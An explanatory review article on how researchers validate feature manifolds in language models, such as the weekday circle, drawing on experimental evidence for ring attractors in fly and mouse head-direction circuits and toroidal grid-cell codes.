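# Validating feature manifolds in language models: lessons from ring attractors and grid cells

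## What it means to claim that a model has a feature manifold

A feature manifold is a low-dimensional curve or surface in the space of a neural network's internal values, whose points researchers take to stand for the values of one concept. In the best-known example, when a language model reads the names of the seven days, its internal values for them lie in calendar order around a rough circle. Researchers have reported similar shapes for months, years, numbers, colours, temperatures and the count of characters in a line of text. Neuroscientists had earlier described a ring in the activity of cells that track the direction of an animal's head, and a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in the activity of grid cells, which track its position. Saying that a model "has a manifold" can mean at least six things, and evidence for one of them often doesn't establish the others.

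### Activations and neural states

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the list at each position separately. Both add their results to the list they started from. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and the list at one layer and one token position an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model used in much of the research on weekdays, the residual stream passes through 32 layers and holds 4,096 numbers at each position.

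A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space with 4,096 axes, called activation space. Neuroscientists represent neural activity the same way. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) treats the firing rates of N neurons at one instant as a point, the neural state, in a space with one axis per neuron. The point moves as the animal moves, and the positions it visits may form a shape. For a language model, researchers usually collect the points by feeding in many prompts and recording the activation at the same layer and the same kind of token each time.

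### Manifolds and their dimensions

Jazayeri and Ostojic define a manifold as an idealised continuous set of points and describe it by its intrinsic and embedding dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of continuous variables that can specify a point on the manifold. The embedding dimension is the number of dimensions of the surrounding space that the manifold extends into. For example, the circle (cos θ, sin θ) has intrinsic dimension one, because the angle θ specifies each point, and embedding dimension two, because the circle extends in both dimensions of the plane. The helix (cos t, sin t, ct), where c is a nonzero constant, also has intrinsic dimension one, but its embedding dimension is three.

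A two-dimensional plot of activations can hide part of their shape. For example, a helix viewed along its axis looks like a circle, although a circle closes on itself and a segment of a helix has two ends. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) replotted the published weekday and month circles in three dimensions and found bends that the two-dimensional view had hidden. Real activations also form noisy clouds, and nobody has shown that they satisfy the mathematical definition of a manifold. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges in a footnote that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

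### Four tools

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The points can be plotted along the first two or three directions, and the number of directions needed to capture a chosen share of the variance, commonly 80%, is an estimate of the embedding dimension. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) applied PCA to Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They averaged the activations for each count of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150, and found that six directions captured 95% of the variance among the averages. The averages trace a twisting curve with an intrinsic dimension of one.

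A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with weights fitted to predict a concept's value. A probe for character count reached an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect prediction, even though the average activations do not lie along a line. An accurate probe therefore shows that the information is present but gives very little evidence about its shape.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many directions at once. Researchers then try to label each direction by looking at the text on which it is active.

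A tuning curve plots a neuron's response against the value of some variable. For instance, a place cell in a rodent's brain responds most when the animal is at one spot. Directions from a sparse dictionary also have tuning curves. Gurnee and colleagues found ten directions that each respond to a range of character counts, including one for roughly 35 to 55 characters and one for 45 to 65. Overlapping curves like these can cover a whole manifold, each covering one part, which researchers call tiling.

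### From directions to manifolds

For years the standard picture of activation space had straight lines in it and no curves. Early word models supported arithmetic such as king − man + woman ≈ queen, which suggested that a concept like gender corresponds to a direction. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic put this forward as a general hypothesis, that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that used the name by December 2025. On this view an activation is a sum

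x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

where each w is the fixed direction of one feature and each a is the feature's intensity. Only a few features are active at a time and their directions are almost perpendicular, so a model can store many more features than it has axes. Researchers call this crowding superposition.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) challenged the assumption that every feature has a single direction in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Their main evidence was the weekday circle, which they found in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B along with a circle of months. To rule out that the circle was two single-direction features side by side, they defined a feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes can split it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A circle meets this definition because a point's horizontal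 coordinate restricts its vertical coordinate to two possible values, while latitude and longitude do not because they can vary independently.

Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 work, replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the original wording had conflated the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considered the second idea much deeper. It requires that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature changes its intensity. A manifold can meet both conditions. Each of its points defines a ray from the origin, moving along the ray makes the feature stronger or weaker, and moving at an angle to the ray changes the feature's meaning. Lee and colleagues list the weekday circle as a counterexample to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that all features are single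 directions, but it is not a counterexample to Olah's version.

Modell and colleagues' mathematical theory of the wider view keeps the sum but lets each direction w vary with the input, inside a subspace that belongs to the feature. They define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between any two of them. It may be a single value (the Eiffel Tower), an interval (the years of a century) or a loop (the hues). Their continuous correspondence hypothesis is that a continuous one-to-one map takes each value to its direction. If the hypothesis is true and the set of values is closed and bounded, the directions have the same topology as the values, with the same connected pieces, holes and branches. They also prove that lengths along the manifold are proportional to lengths in the feature, given a further assumption about how the similarity of nearby directions falls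 off with distance.

They also suggest why a model would represent a value along a curve that bends through more dimensions than it seems to need. If the model has separate directions for z, z² and z³, a later layer can compute any cubic function of z as a weighted sum, which it could not do from z alone.

The theory does not answer the main question for weekdays, because it predicts seven separate points if the feature is a set of seven values and an unbroken loop if the feature is time of the week.

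The interpretability company Goodfire has turned the manifold view into a research programme, which it presented in the four posts of *The Neural Geometry Series* (May 2026). The opening post, *The World Inside Neural Networks*, calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable" and describes geometric structures as the data structures on which a network's computations operate. Part of its argument is that sparse autoencoders break a manifold into pieces that are hard to interpret individually. For example, Goodfire found a curve in a language model that orders words by how well their endings rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The dictionary directions that reconstruct this curve have labels such as words containing "Port" or words related to absorption, but none that mention rhyme. Bhalla and colleagues relate the programme to the linear representation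 hypothesis by defining an additive mixture of manifolds, in which an activation is a sum of points from several manifolds. The hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray. They use the definition as a working model and do not claim that real networks satisfy it.

### Six claims about one circle

The existence of curved arrangements is now hard to dispute. Calling them data structures is a stronger claim, since a data structure is something that a program reads and operates on. The table lists six claims that a report of a manifold may contain.

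| Claim | In general | For the weekday circle |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | The average activations for a concept's values lie in a meaningful order or shape | The seven averages follow the calendar around a rough circle |
| Topology | The occupied set has a given global form | The activations form one closed loop around a hole |
| Causal content | Changing the activation within a subspace changes the value the model acts on | Moving the activation from Monday's place to Thursday's makes the model answer as if the prompt had named Thursday |
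| Continuity | Points between the observed values occur naturally and stand for intermediate values | Some ordinary text puts the activation between two days, and the model treats it as a time between them |
| Computational use | The model's weights carry out an operation that depends on the shape | To find the day three days after Friday, the weights turn the point three sevenths of the way round |
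| Attractor | The system's own dynamics return perturbed states to the manifold and hold them there | A push off the circle dies away while the day stays the same |

The arrangement claim needs the least evidence. For each day of the week, a researcher averages the activations over all prompts that name it, then checks the order of the seven resulting centroids. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) did this for three models and found that the shortest closed route through the centroids follows the calendar. Seven points allow 360 different closed routes, so the match is unlikely to be chance. But seven separate points do not form a loop. The circle in the published figures is a curve that researchers fitted through the centroids, and the fitting procedure alone determines its path between them. A topology claim needs activations that fill the gaps between the centroids,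 or a principled reason to connect them.

A representation can causally affect a model's answers without being continuous. Suppose an experimenter replaces Monday's centroid with Thursday's, and the model's answers change to match. This shows that the subspace carries the day, but it doesn't test the arc between the centroids. The experiment would work equally well if the seven centroids were scattered in no order. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekday representation is roughly a set of seven discrete states that happen to lie in a circle. The reverse case is also possible. Activations might drift smoothly from one day towards the next as a text mentions later hours, without any later layer using the drift.

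Olah nevertheless proposed continuity as a reason to speak of a manifold rather than a group of one-dimensional features that occur together. In his example, if a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of a continuous representation.

A model can contain a real shape without using it in the calculation it seems suited to. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found circles of weekdays and months in Llama 3.1 8B, but the model answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding six and eight as ordinary base-10 numbers and converting fourteen to February. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do use such shapes. The heads' weights rotate the curve for the current character count to align it with the curve for the line width, which lets the heads detect that the end of the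 line is near.

To claim that a system has an attractor is to claim that it returns to certain states after a disturbance, which a plot of its activations cannot establish. A population of neurons that merely copied a compass would trace out a ring but would have no tendency to return to it after a push. Attractors can also be discrete, such as seven separate stable states that each pull back a disturbed activation. A continuous attractor is a connected set of stable states to which nearby states flow, with little or no drift along the set. Neuroscientists have made this stronger claim about the head-direction ring.

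In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) measured how often some of these claims hold when others fail. They studied two-digit addition and multiplication in three models and ran four tests on each concept at each layer: whether a linear method can decode it, what shape it forms, whether the shape belongs to that concept or comes from a related one, and whether the output depends on the shape. Without preprocessing, 89% of cases passed the decoding test. Of the 1,330 cases where the third test gave a result, only 46 passed all four. They consider this count conservative because a case must clear a separate threshold at every stage. Their causal test never moves an activation along the shape, so it tests only for causal content. In 81% of the 1,330 cases, the shape came from a related concept, and these shapes affected the output about as often as the others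 did.

Each of these claims also holds only for a particular place in the network and a particular set of inputs. "Llama has a weekday circle", for example, means that a circle was found at certain layers and tokens, on certain prompts. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation must name the model, the location in the network, the definition of the feature and the dataset to be well defined. The same applies to claims about curves. *Context Is King* (2026) reports that in two model families the geometry of a set of concepts, including days, follows the relations specified in the prompt and is not fixed in the weights.

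### Consequences for steering and auditing

Steering means changing an activation while the model runs to alter its output. The usual method adds a fixed vector, which moves the activation in a straight line. In Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a straight path across the weekday circle raised the probability of words that are not days, while a path along the fitted curve moved probability from each day to the next. Switching the model from one day to another requires causal content and a clean route, but choosing an intermediate setting, such as making the model somewhat more cautious, also requires continuity. Without continuity, the halfway point is an activation that does not occur in ordinary use, and there is little basis for predicting what the model will do there.

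Auditors read activations to find out what a model is tracking and how it will behave. If the causal-content claim is false, a monitor can report a concept's value accurately while the model's behaviour depends on something else. If the computational-use claim is false, the auditor will look for failures in the wrong place. For example, an auditor who assumed that the model adds months by rotating around a circle would expect "two months after December" to be no harder than "two months after March", because rotation works the same way from every starting point. Feucht and colleagues found that, for offsets of up to one full cycle, most of Llama's errors were on questions whose answer runs past the end of the cycle.

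## How the head-direction ring was shown to be an attractor

Head-direction cells are neurons that each fire most when an animal faces a particular direction, and together they cover the full circle. Neuroscientists first found them in rodents and later found similar cells in bats, monkeys and insects. Because direction is circular, the cells' combined activity should trace out a closed loop, even if each cell only relays a signal from the senses. The attractor claim is that connections among the cells keep the activity on the loop, including when the senses supply no direction. To test this claim, researchers had to remove the sensory input, disturb the activity and trace the wiring.

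### The ring attractor model

Theorists published ring models of the head-direction system in the mid-1990s. A simple version places N neurons around a circle in order of the direction each one prefers. The circle is only a way of drawing the connections, and the cells themselves may lie anywhere in the brain. The firing rate rᵢ of neuron i, whose preferred direction is θᵢ, changes according to

τ drᵢ/dt = −rᵢ + f(Σⱼ W(θᵢ − θⱼ) rⱼ + b)

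The term −rᵢ makes a neuron's activity decay when it receives no input. The sum is the input from the other neurons, weighted by the connection strengths W. Every neuron also receives the same constant input b. The function f converts the total input into a non-negative firing rate, and τ sets how quickly activity changes.

W depends only on the angle between two neurons' preferred directions. It is positive for small angles and negative for larger ones, so neurons excite those with similar preferences and inhibit the rest. Suppose the neurons around 90° are slightly more active than the others. They excite their neighbours, which excite them in return, and they inhibit neurons elsewhere on the circle. The difference in activity grows until inhibition and the limits on firing rates stop it. The network settles with one group of neighbouring neurons active and the others nearly silent. Researchers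 call the active group a bump, and its centre represents the direction the animal is facing.

The bump can settle anywhere on the circle. W depends only on differences between angles, so rotating a stable pattern gives another stable pattern. If a bump at 90° can sustain itself, so can a bump at 91°. With many neurons, these patterns form an almost continuous ring of stable states. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2022) gives three conditions that are generally sufficient for such a network: activity must stay bounded, local excitation must compete with broader inhibition strongly enough to create a pattern, and the connection strengths must have a continuous symmetry, such as the rotational symmetry of W.

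If noise changes the firing of random neurons, the connections return the activity to the ring of stable states and restore the bump, but if something moves the whole bump to another direction, it stays there because the new position is as stable as the old one. In a network of N neurons, random noise spreads over N dimensions and the ring extends along only one of them at any point, so only about 1/N of the noise moves the bump. These small movements accumulate, so every noisy ring eventually drifts. Khona and Fiete give the variance of this drift as proportional to T/N, where T is the elapsed time, so a ring with twice as many neurons takes twice as long to build up the same variance.

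To track an animal's turns, the network also needs a way to move the bump. The usual solution adds two more copies of the ring. In one copy, each neuron's output lands slightly clockwise of its own position, and in the other it lands slightly anticlockwise. While the animal keeps still, the two copies push equally hard and the bump stays where it is. When the animal turns, a signal carrying its turning velocity makes one copy more active, and the bump moves in that copy's direction. If ω is the turning velocity and the bump starts at θ(0), its position at time t is

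θ(t) = θ(0) + ∫₀ᵗ ω(s) ds

Researchers call the network an integrator because it adds up the animal's turning velocity over time. To track which way the animal is facing, it needs sensory input only about how fast the animal is turning.

The theorists who built these models had recordings of only one or a few neurons at a time, so their claims about whole populations and wiring were predictions. There should be only one bump of activity at any moment, and it should persist in darkness but slowly drift. Some cells should respond to both direction and turning, with outputs offset to one side. If two cells' preferred directions are 40° apart in one room, they should remain 40° apart in every other room and during sleep, because the connections between the cells stay the same. Researchers could test this last prediction by recording just two cells at once. According to Khona and Fiete, even before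 large recordings became available, such measurements had shown that the relationships between rodent head-direction cells are stable across environments.

### What counts as evidence

Khona and Fiete set out four main predictions that a proposed attractor should satisfy. The table gives each prediction a shorthand name, and the last column applies it to head direction.

| Criterion | What it requires | For the head-direction ring |
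|---|---|---|
| Localisation | The system's states lie on or near a low-dimensional set | Activity forms a single bump of a standard shape |
| Return | After a perturbation, the state flows quickly back to the set | A distorted bump recovers, and a second bump disappears |
| Invariance | The set stays the same over time, across conditions and behavioural states, after the removal of tuned input, and when the relation between internal states and the outside world changes | The same ring appears in light, in darkness, in new rooms and in sleep |
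| Isometry, for integrators only | Equal changes in the outside variable take up equal lengths of the set | A 10° turn moves the state equally far along the ring from any starting direction |

Tuned input favours some states on the ring over others, as the sight of a landmark does. A test is cleanest without it, because a landmark could hold the bump in place even if the network had no stable states. Khona and Fiete also look for anatomical evidence, such as neurons that physically form a ring or connections with a visible symmetry. They treat such evidence as strong support for the mechanism, but neither necessary nor sufficient. Scrambling the locations of the neurons while preserving every connection would leave the attractor unchanged.

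Localisation and return can both occur without an attractor. If an animal's behaviour and sensory input vary in only a few ways, the activity they drive will be low-dimensional. A feedforward network, in which signals pass through without looping back, can also reduce a rich input to a few dimensions. A disturbance in such a network disappears as soon as the next input arrives, which resembles a return to the manifold. Khona and Fiete therefore call invariance the defining prediction. A feedforward network cannot produce the same states once the input that drove them is gone.

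A region may also show a ring that another region generates. To locate the source, an experimenter can push the activity along the ring and then stop. If the new direction persists, the region either generates the ring or sends signals to the region that does. If the region only receives a copy of the activity, the next incoming signal overwrites the change.

### A single bump in the fly's brain

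In fruit flies, researchers can watch all the compass neurons at once. The input branches of these cells, now called E-PG neurons, divide a doughnut-shaped structure, the ellipsoid body, into 16 wedges. For *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) held flies by the head and let them walk on a ball floating on air. The flies' turns rotated a scene on a surrounding screen. The experimenters measured the neurons' activity with a calcium indicator, a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active.

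A single bump moved around the ellipsoid body as the fly turned. The neurons were representing the fly's orientation rather than the layout of the visual scene. If the wedges had formed a map of the scene, more features should have produced a wider or more complicated pattern. But the bump's average width was 82° when the fly saw one vertical stripe and 85° when it saw several features, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the screen showed two identical stripes, there was still only one bump.

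Seelig and Jayaraman then put 11 flies in complete darkness. A single bump formed again and followed the flies' turns, with an error that grew over time. When a fly stood still in the dark, it had neither landmarks nor turning signals to update its compass. Across 499 such pauses, which lasted 6.7 seconds on average and sometimes more than 30 seconds, the direction shown by the bump changed during the pause by an average of 0.017 radians (about 1°), with a standard deviation of 0.76 radians (about 44°). Individual pauses therefore often ended with a sizeable error, but the errors nearly cancelled out on average.

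The indicator's glow fades in about 0.4 seconds, so it cannot explain a memory that lasts half a minute. The result also rules out a code that needs vision or movement to specify the direction from moment to moment. It leaves open whether the neurons needed input from one another to keep firing. Some neurons can keep firing through processes inside the cell, and Seelig and Jayaraman acknowledged that such processes could explain the persistence without a ring attractor.

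### Replacing the bump with an artificial one

Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested this by imposing a new direction on the circuit. They engineered flies whose E-PG neurons glowed when active and fired when hit by laser light. While a tethered fly flew in darkness, they aimed the laser at one part of the ellipsoid body, away from the existing bump. As a second bump grew there, the original bump weakened and then disappeared, although the laser had not touched it.

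After the experimenters turned off the laser, the artificial bump shrank to the strength of a natural one, then stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away. As the model predicts, the unnatural features of the activity (the second bump and the excess strength) disappeared, while the new direction, which was a position on the ring, persisted.

The first bump could instead have disappeared because strong activity in the ellipsoid body blocked sensory signals on their way to the other neurons, without any direct competition between the bumps. To test this, Kim and colleagues stimulated two places at once, holding the laser power constant at one and raising it at the other. Above a certain power, the second bump always suppressed the first, even though the laser was still driving the first one directly. Mutual inhibition within the circuit would produce this result.

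A winner-take-all network also permits only one active group, so mutual inhibition alone doesn't make a ring. The groups in such a network have no order, and noise should sometimes make a bump vanish and reappear far away. The artificial bumps instead drifted gradually to neighbouring positions, which suggests that neighbouring neurons excite each other.

Kim and colleagues argue that the observations together rule out persistence within single cells as the full explanation, and also rule out a slowly fading visual signal. The E-PG neurons also cannot just be reflecting the output of another circuit, because changing their activity changed the direction that the network then held. Vivek Jayaraman, the senior researcher on both fly experiments, called the fly circuit "the clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor" in the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring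 for Navigation* (2017).

The experiments also narrowed down the form of the connections. Several patterns of excitation and inhibition can sustain a bump, and Kim and colleagues compared two extremes. In a global model, connection strength varies gradually around the whole circle. In a local model, each neuron excites only close neighbours, and inhibition is equally strong everywhere else. In either model, a strong, narrow input at a distant location can make the bump jump there without passing through the positions in between. A longer jump requires a stronger input in the global model, whereas the required strength is the same for every distance in the local model.

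The laser power needed for a 90° jump did not differ significantly from the power needed for a 180° jump (P = 0.102). This result alone is weak evidence, because a small experiment can miss a real difference. But the estimated input strength also matched the local model and was lower than the global model required. The evidence therefore best supported narrow excitation with flat, long-range inhibition.

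### Neurons that move the bump

The model also predicted cells that move the bump when the animal turns. Green, Adachi and colleagues (2017), in *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila*, identified these as P-EN neurons. E-PG neurons send signals from the ellipsoid body to the protocerebral bridge, which has a left and a right half. P-EN neurons carry signals back, with those from the left half connecting to the ellipsoid body one step clockwise of where the signal began and those from the right half one step anticlockwise. Turner-Evans and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, found the same offset in a parallel study.

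This arrangement suggests how a turn could move the bump. When the fly turns right, the P-EN neurons in the right half should become more active than those in the left half. They then excite E-PG neurons on the anticlockwise side of the bump, shifting it that way. Green and colleagues imaged the neurons during turns and found the expected imbalance, which increased with the fly's turning speed.

They then blocked the P-EN neurons' output with a protein that stops neurons from releasing chemical signals at higher temperatures. In one example fly in darkness, the correlation between the speed of the bump and the speed of the fly's turns fell from 0.78 at 22 °C to 0.36 at 32 °C. In a control fly that carried the gene for the protein but did not produce it in these neurons, it fell from 0.75 to 0.64. Across groups of 11 or 12 flies, the drop was significantly larger in the blocked flies than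 in the controls. The block did not consistently impair how well the bump followed a visible bar. This would be expected if the P-EN neurons update the compass from the fly's own movement while landmarks act through another route.

Finally, Green and colleagues activated small groups of P-EN neurons. Stimulating the left half of the bridge moved the E-PG activity to one side of the stimulated spot, and stimulating the right half moved it to the other side, as the offsets predict. Together with the blocking experiment, this is evidence against the possibility that another circuit computes each new heading and sends it to the E-PG neurons.

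Some findings did not match the original theory. There are two types of P-EN neuron. Activity in one type leads the moving bump, as in the models, but activity in the other trails the bump and begins later in a turn. Green and colleagues suggest that the leading type may start the bump's movement and the trailing type may stop it, a role earlier models did not include. Their genetic tools labelled a mixture of both types, so the experiments do not show how much each contributes. At 34 °C, the bump also became dim or blurred, which suggests that P-EN neurons may help sustain it as well as move it.

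The bump's position also affects what the fly does. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025) used the same kind of stimulation to make the bump jump while flies were walking on a steady course. If a fly steers by comparing the bump with a goal direction, a jump should make it feel off course. The flies typically made a corrective turn shortly afterwards, and in 40% of trials the turn brought the bump back to its starting position. When the bump jumped clockwise, the fly usually turned right, which moves the bump anticlockwise. In the terms used for language models, this is evidence for causal content, and the P-EN experiments are evidence for computational use.

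### The wiring diagram

A ring attractor needs recurrent connections, through which neurons influence their own later activity. Anatomists had inferred the loop between E-PG and P-EN neurons from the shapes of the cells, and an early electron-microscope study had traced part of it by hand. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (2021), which used a much more complete map of the fly's neurons and synapses, reports that both types of P-EN neuron form recurrent loops with the E-PG neurons, with clockwise or anticlockwise shifts. A purely feedforward explanation of the fly's compass would leave out these loops. The P-EN neurons also appear to receive turning-velocity signals in a neighbouring structure, the noduli.

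Khona and Fiete conclude that the fly circuit "quite literally implements" the double-ring design that theorists had proposed for integrating velocity. The match is persuasive because the theorists developed that design for rodents, long before anyone had traced the fly's wiring. But a map of synapses alone does not show how strongly one neuron affects another, so it cannot establish that the loops are strong enough to sustain a bump of activity.

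Simulations help to fill this gap. Kakaria and de Bivort (2017), in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model*, simulated the neurons of the protocerebral bridge and found that they behaved as a ring attractor. *The head direction circuit of two insect species* (2020) modelled the circuits of the fruit fly and the locust. In both models, a brief stimulus created a lasting bump, and stimulating the P-EN neurons on one side of the brain moved it around the ring. These models show that such circuits can work as ring attractors, given suitable connection strengths. The evidence that the living circuit does so still comes from experiments that disturbed its activity.

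### Recovering the ring in mice

Nobody has yet measured the pattern of connections between mammalian head-direction cells, as *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (2024) points out. The case for an attractor in mammals therefore depends on the cells' activity. Khona and Fiete rely mainly on an analysis that Fiete co-authored. It used recordings from the anterodorsal thalamic nucleus of seven mice while they searched for food in an open arena and while they slept.

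The team found the ring without using the direction the mice were facing. They included every thalamic cell in the recordings, whether or not it responded to direction. They counted each cell's spikes in windows of about a tenth of a second and treated the counts from each window as a point in activity space. Persistent homology, which counts the loops and voids in a cloud of points across a range of distance scales, showed one loop and no sign of a torus or anything more complex. The team then fitted a closed curve to the points and gave each position on it an angle in proportion to its distance along the curve.

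They compared the angles with the measured head directions only after these steps. The two agreed closely, apart from the starting point and direction of rotation, which the method cannot determine. This agreement supports isometry because the angles came from lengths along the curve. If some directions had taken up more of the ring than others, the two sets of angles would not have matched.

The design also addressed the possibility that the activity was simple only because the animal's behaviour was. The mice varied their position on the floor, direction, running speed and turning speed, which makes at least five dimensions, but the cells' activity followed only one. The angle on the ring accounted for 94% of the neurons' shared variation and predicted their firing better than the measured head direction did. The cells apparently tracked the animal's internal estimate of its direction,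 which can differ from the true direction.

A feedforward pathway from the senses could still have produced these results if it passed on only direction. The sleep recordings tested that explanation. In rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the mouse's brain receives no directional input from the world, yet the activity lay on the same ring as in waking, and the represented direction wandered around it. If the senses alone kept the activity on the ring, it would not be expected to stay there without that input.

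The result does not extend to non-REM sleep, when the activity had additional dimensions that a single ring does not describe. The team that made the original recordings had found that the relationships between pairs of cells survived in this stage too, while the represented direction moved about ten times faster than in waking. The connections between the cells therefore seem to constrain the activity throughout sleep, but they confine it to a single ring only some of the time.

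The evidence that activity returns to the ring is weaker in mice than in flies. Khona and Fiete consider the criterion met because activity flowed back to the ring after natural perturbations, which are chance departures that the experimenters observed but did not cause. But spike counts are noisy, and an unusually high count in one window tends to be followed by one closer to average, even in a network with no attractor. The experimenters also simulated neurons that followed a perfect ring and fired with independent random noise, and the simulated cloud of points closely matched the real one. Much of the apparent distance from the ring may therefore have been noise in the counts, not activity that had actually left the ring. An experiment that pushed the mouse's activity off the ring, as the laser did in flies, would avoid this problem.

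The mouse recordings also don't show where the ring originates. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* (2024) recovered a ring from cells in the postsubiculum, a cortical area that receives signals from the anterodorsal thalamic nucleus, and used it to read out the represented direction in both waking and REM sleep. At least one of these two regions could inherit its ring from elsewhere. In 2017 the Simons Foundation reported that scientists had no definitive evidence of where ring attractor cells are in the rat brain. Khona and Fiete argue that researchers can establish that the brain uses an attractor without knowing which circuit produces it. In flies, the laser experiment had already tied the dynamics to the E-PG neurons.

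### Whether the ring is truly continuous

A perfect continuous attractor requires perfect symmetry, but real neurons and synapses vary. In the 2021 preprint of their review, Khona and Fiete warn that enough damage to the symmetry breaks the ring into separate stable states. A bump between two of these states would drift towards one of them and stop. If the states were close together and the drift was slow, the network would behave like a continuous ring for the few seconds over which a fly or mouse relies on it. The fly's circuit is a natural place to look for such effects because it has few neurons over which irregularities could average out.

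The four criteria in the table do not settle this, because a ring of a hundred closely spaced stable states could pass the tests of localisation, return and invariance, and come very close to isometry. The mouse team also predicted no net flow along the ring, which is more relevant here. Testing that prediction requires measuring drift from each starting direction. The average change of 1° during the fly's pauses is not enough, because bumps that settled into stable states on either side of their starting points would also give an average change near zero. The large scatter in those pauses could come from random drift, attraction to preferred directions or errors in measuring the bump.

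A single angle may not fully describe the fly's compass. Kim and colleagues sometimes saw the strength of the bump change depending on whether the fly was flying. Khona and Fiete note that nobody had yet determined the dimensionality of the fly circuit or mapped its full dynamics, and that the circuit may also help track position in two dimensions. They base their conclusion about the fly on the circuit's wiring combined with recordings of its activity. For the mouse, they rely on the measured shape of the activity, its flow back to the ring and its stability across waking and REM sleep.

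*Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* (2026) reports that when vision and self-motion disagree, the bump may follow a displaced landmark only part of the way, jump to a new position or become unstable. The review takes these responses as a sign of attractor dynamics, since a simple linear filter would blend the two signals smoothly. A continuous ring can produce both jumps and smooth movement. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, the bump jumped in both ring models when the input was strong and narrow, and moved smoothly when it was weak and wide. Either response alone is therefore weak evidence about whether a circuit is a ring attractor. A more demanding test is whether the model predicts how strong an input must be to cause a jump, as the local model did for the fly.

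## Topology as evidence in grid cells and language models

A ring is a natural shape for a circular variable such as head direction. The torus predicted for grid cells is more surprising, because grid cells track positions on a floor, which has no holes. Nobody can recognise a torus by looking at the firing rates of a hundred neurons, so neuroscientists tested for one with persistent homology, the method that had revealed the ring in mice. Other researchers have since applied the method to language models, with smaller samples and less specific claims.

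### Why grid cells should trace out a torus

A grid cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a lattice of equilateral triangles. Grid cells belong to groups called modules. In the standard description, all the cells in a module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, and the lattices differ only in how far each is shifted. If cell i has shift bᵢ, its firing rate at position x is

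rᵢ(x) = f(x − bᵢ)

where the pattern f repeats whenever x moves by one lattice step, a₁ or a₂. Every cell in the module therefore fires at the same rate at x, x + a₁ and x + a₂, and the whole population is in the same state at all three places.

All the distinct states occur within one tile of the lattice, a rhombus with sides a₁ and a₂. When an animal leaves the tile through the right edge, the states from the left edge repeat, and the same is true of the top and bottom. Gluing the left edge to the right makes a tube, and gluing the ends of the tube together makes a torus. Kang, Xu and Morozov (2021), in *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System*, recovered this torus from simulated grid cells when the simulation included enough cells.

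*The Principle of Isomorphism* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general argument for the torus that does not assume a lattice. It starts from the requirements that a code for position should be flat, be bounded (because firing rates have a limit), have no edges, and keep left distinct from right. The total curvature of a closed surface equals 2πχ, where χ is a number that depends only on the surface's topology. A flat surface has zero curvature, so χ must be zero, which is true only of the torus and the Klein bottle. The Klein bottle does not keep left distinct from right, which leaves the torus. However, a torus does not guarantee hexagonal firing patterns. When Xu and colleagues built a network whose activity lay on a torus by design, its units developed these patterns only if the torus was of intermediate size.

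Neither argument relies on connections between the cells, so the population's activity would also form a torus if the cells got their lattice firing patterns from their inputs. Finding a torus while a rat explores an open floor therefore adds little to what the individual firing patterns already imply. As with the head-direction ring, a stronger test is whether the torus persists during sleep or when those patterns are distorted.

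### Counting holes at every distance

Persistent homology links every two points that lie within a threshold distance of each other. It fills in the triangle between any three points that are all linked, and fills in solid shapes between larger groups in the same way. As the threshold rises from zero, separate pieces merge, loops of links appear and later fill in, and hollow spaces (voids) open and close. The output is a barcode, with one bar for each piece, loop or void, running from the distance at which it appears to the distance at which it disappears. Short bars often come from noise, so long bars are more likely to reflect the shape of the data.

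An idealised set of weekday centroids could be seven points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The distance between points k steps apart is 2 sin(πk/7), which gives 0.87 for neighbours, 1.56 for two steps and 1.95 for three. At linking distances below 0.87, the points form seven separate components. At 0.87 each point links to its neighbours, so the components merge into one and a loop appears. At 1.56 new links create triangles along the rim, but the middle stays open. At 1.95 every point links to every other, triangles cover the centre and the loop disappears.

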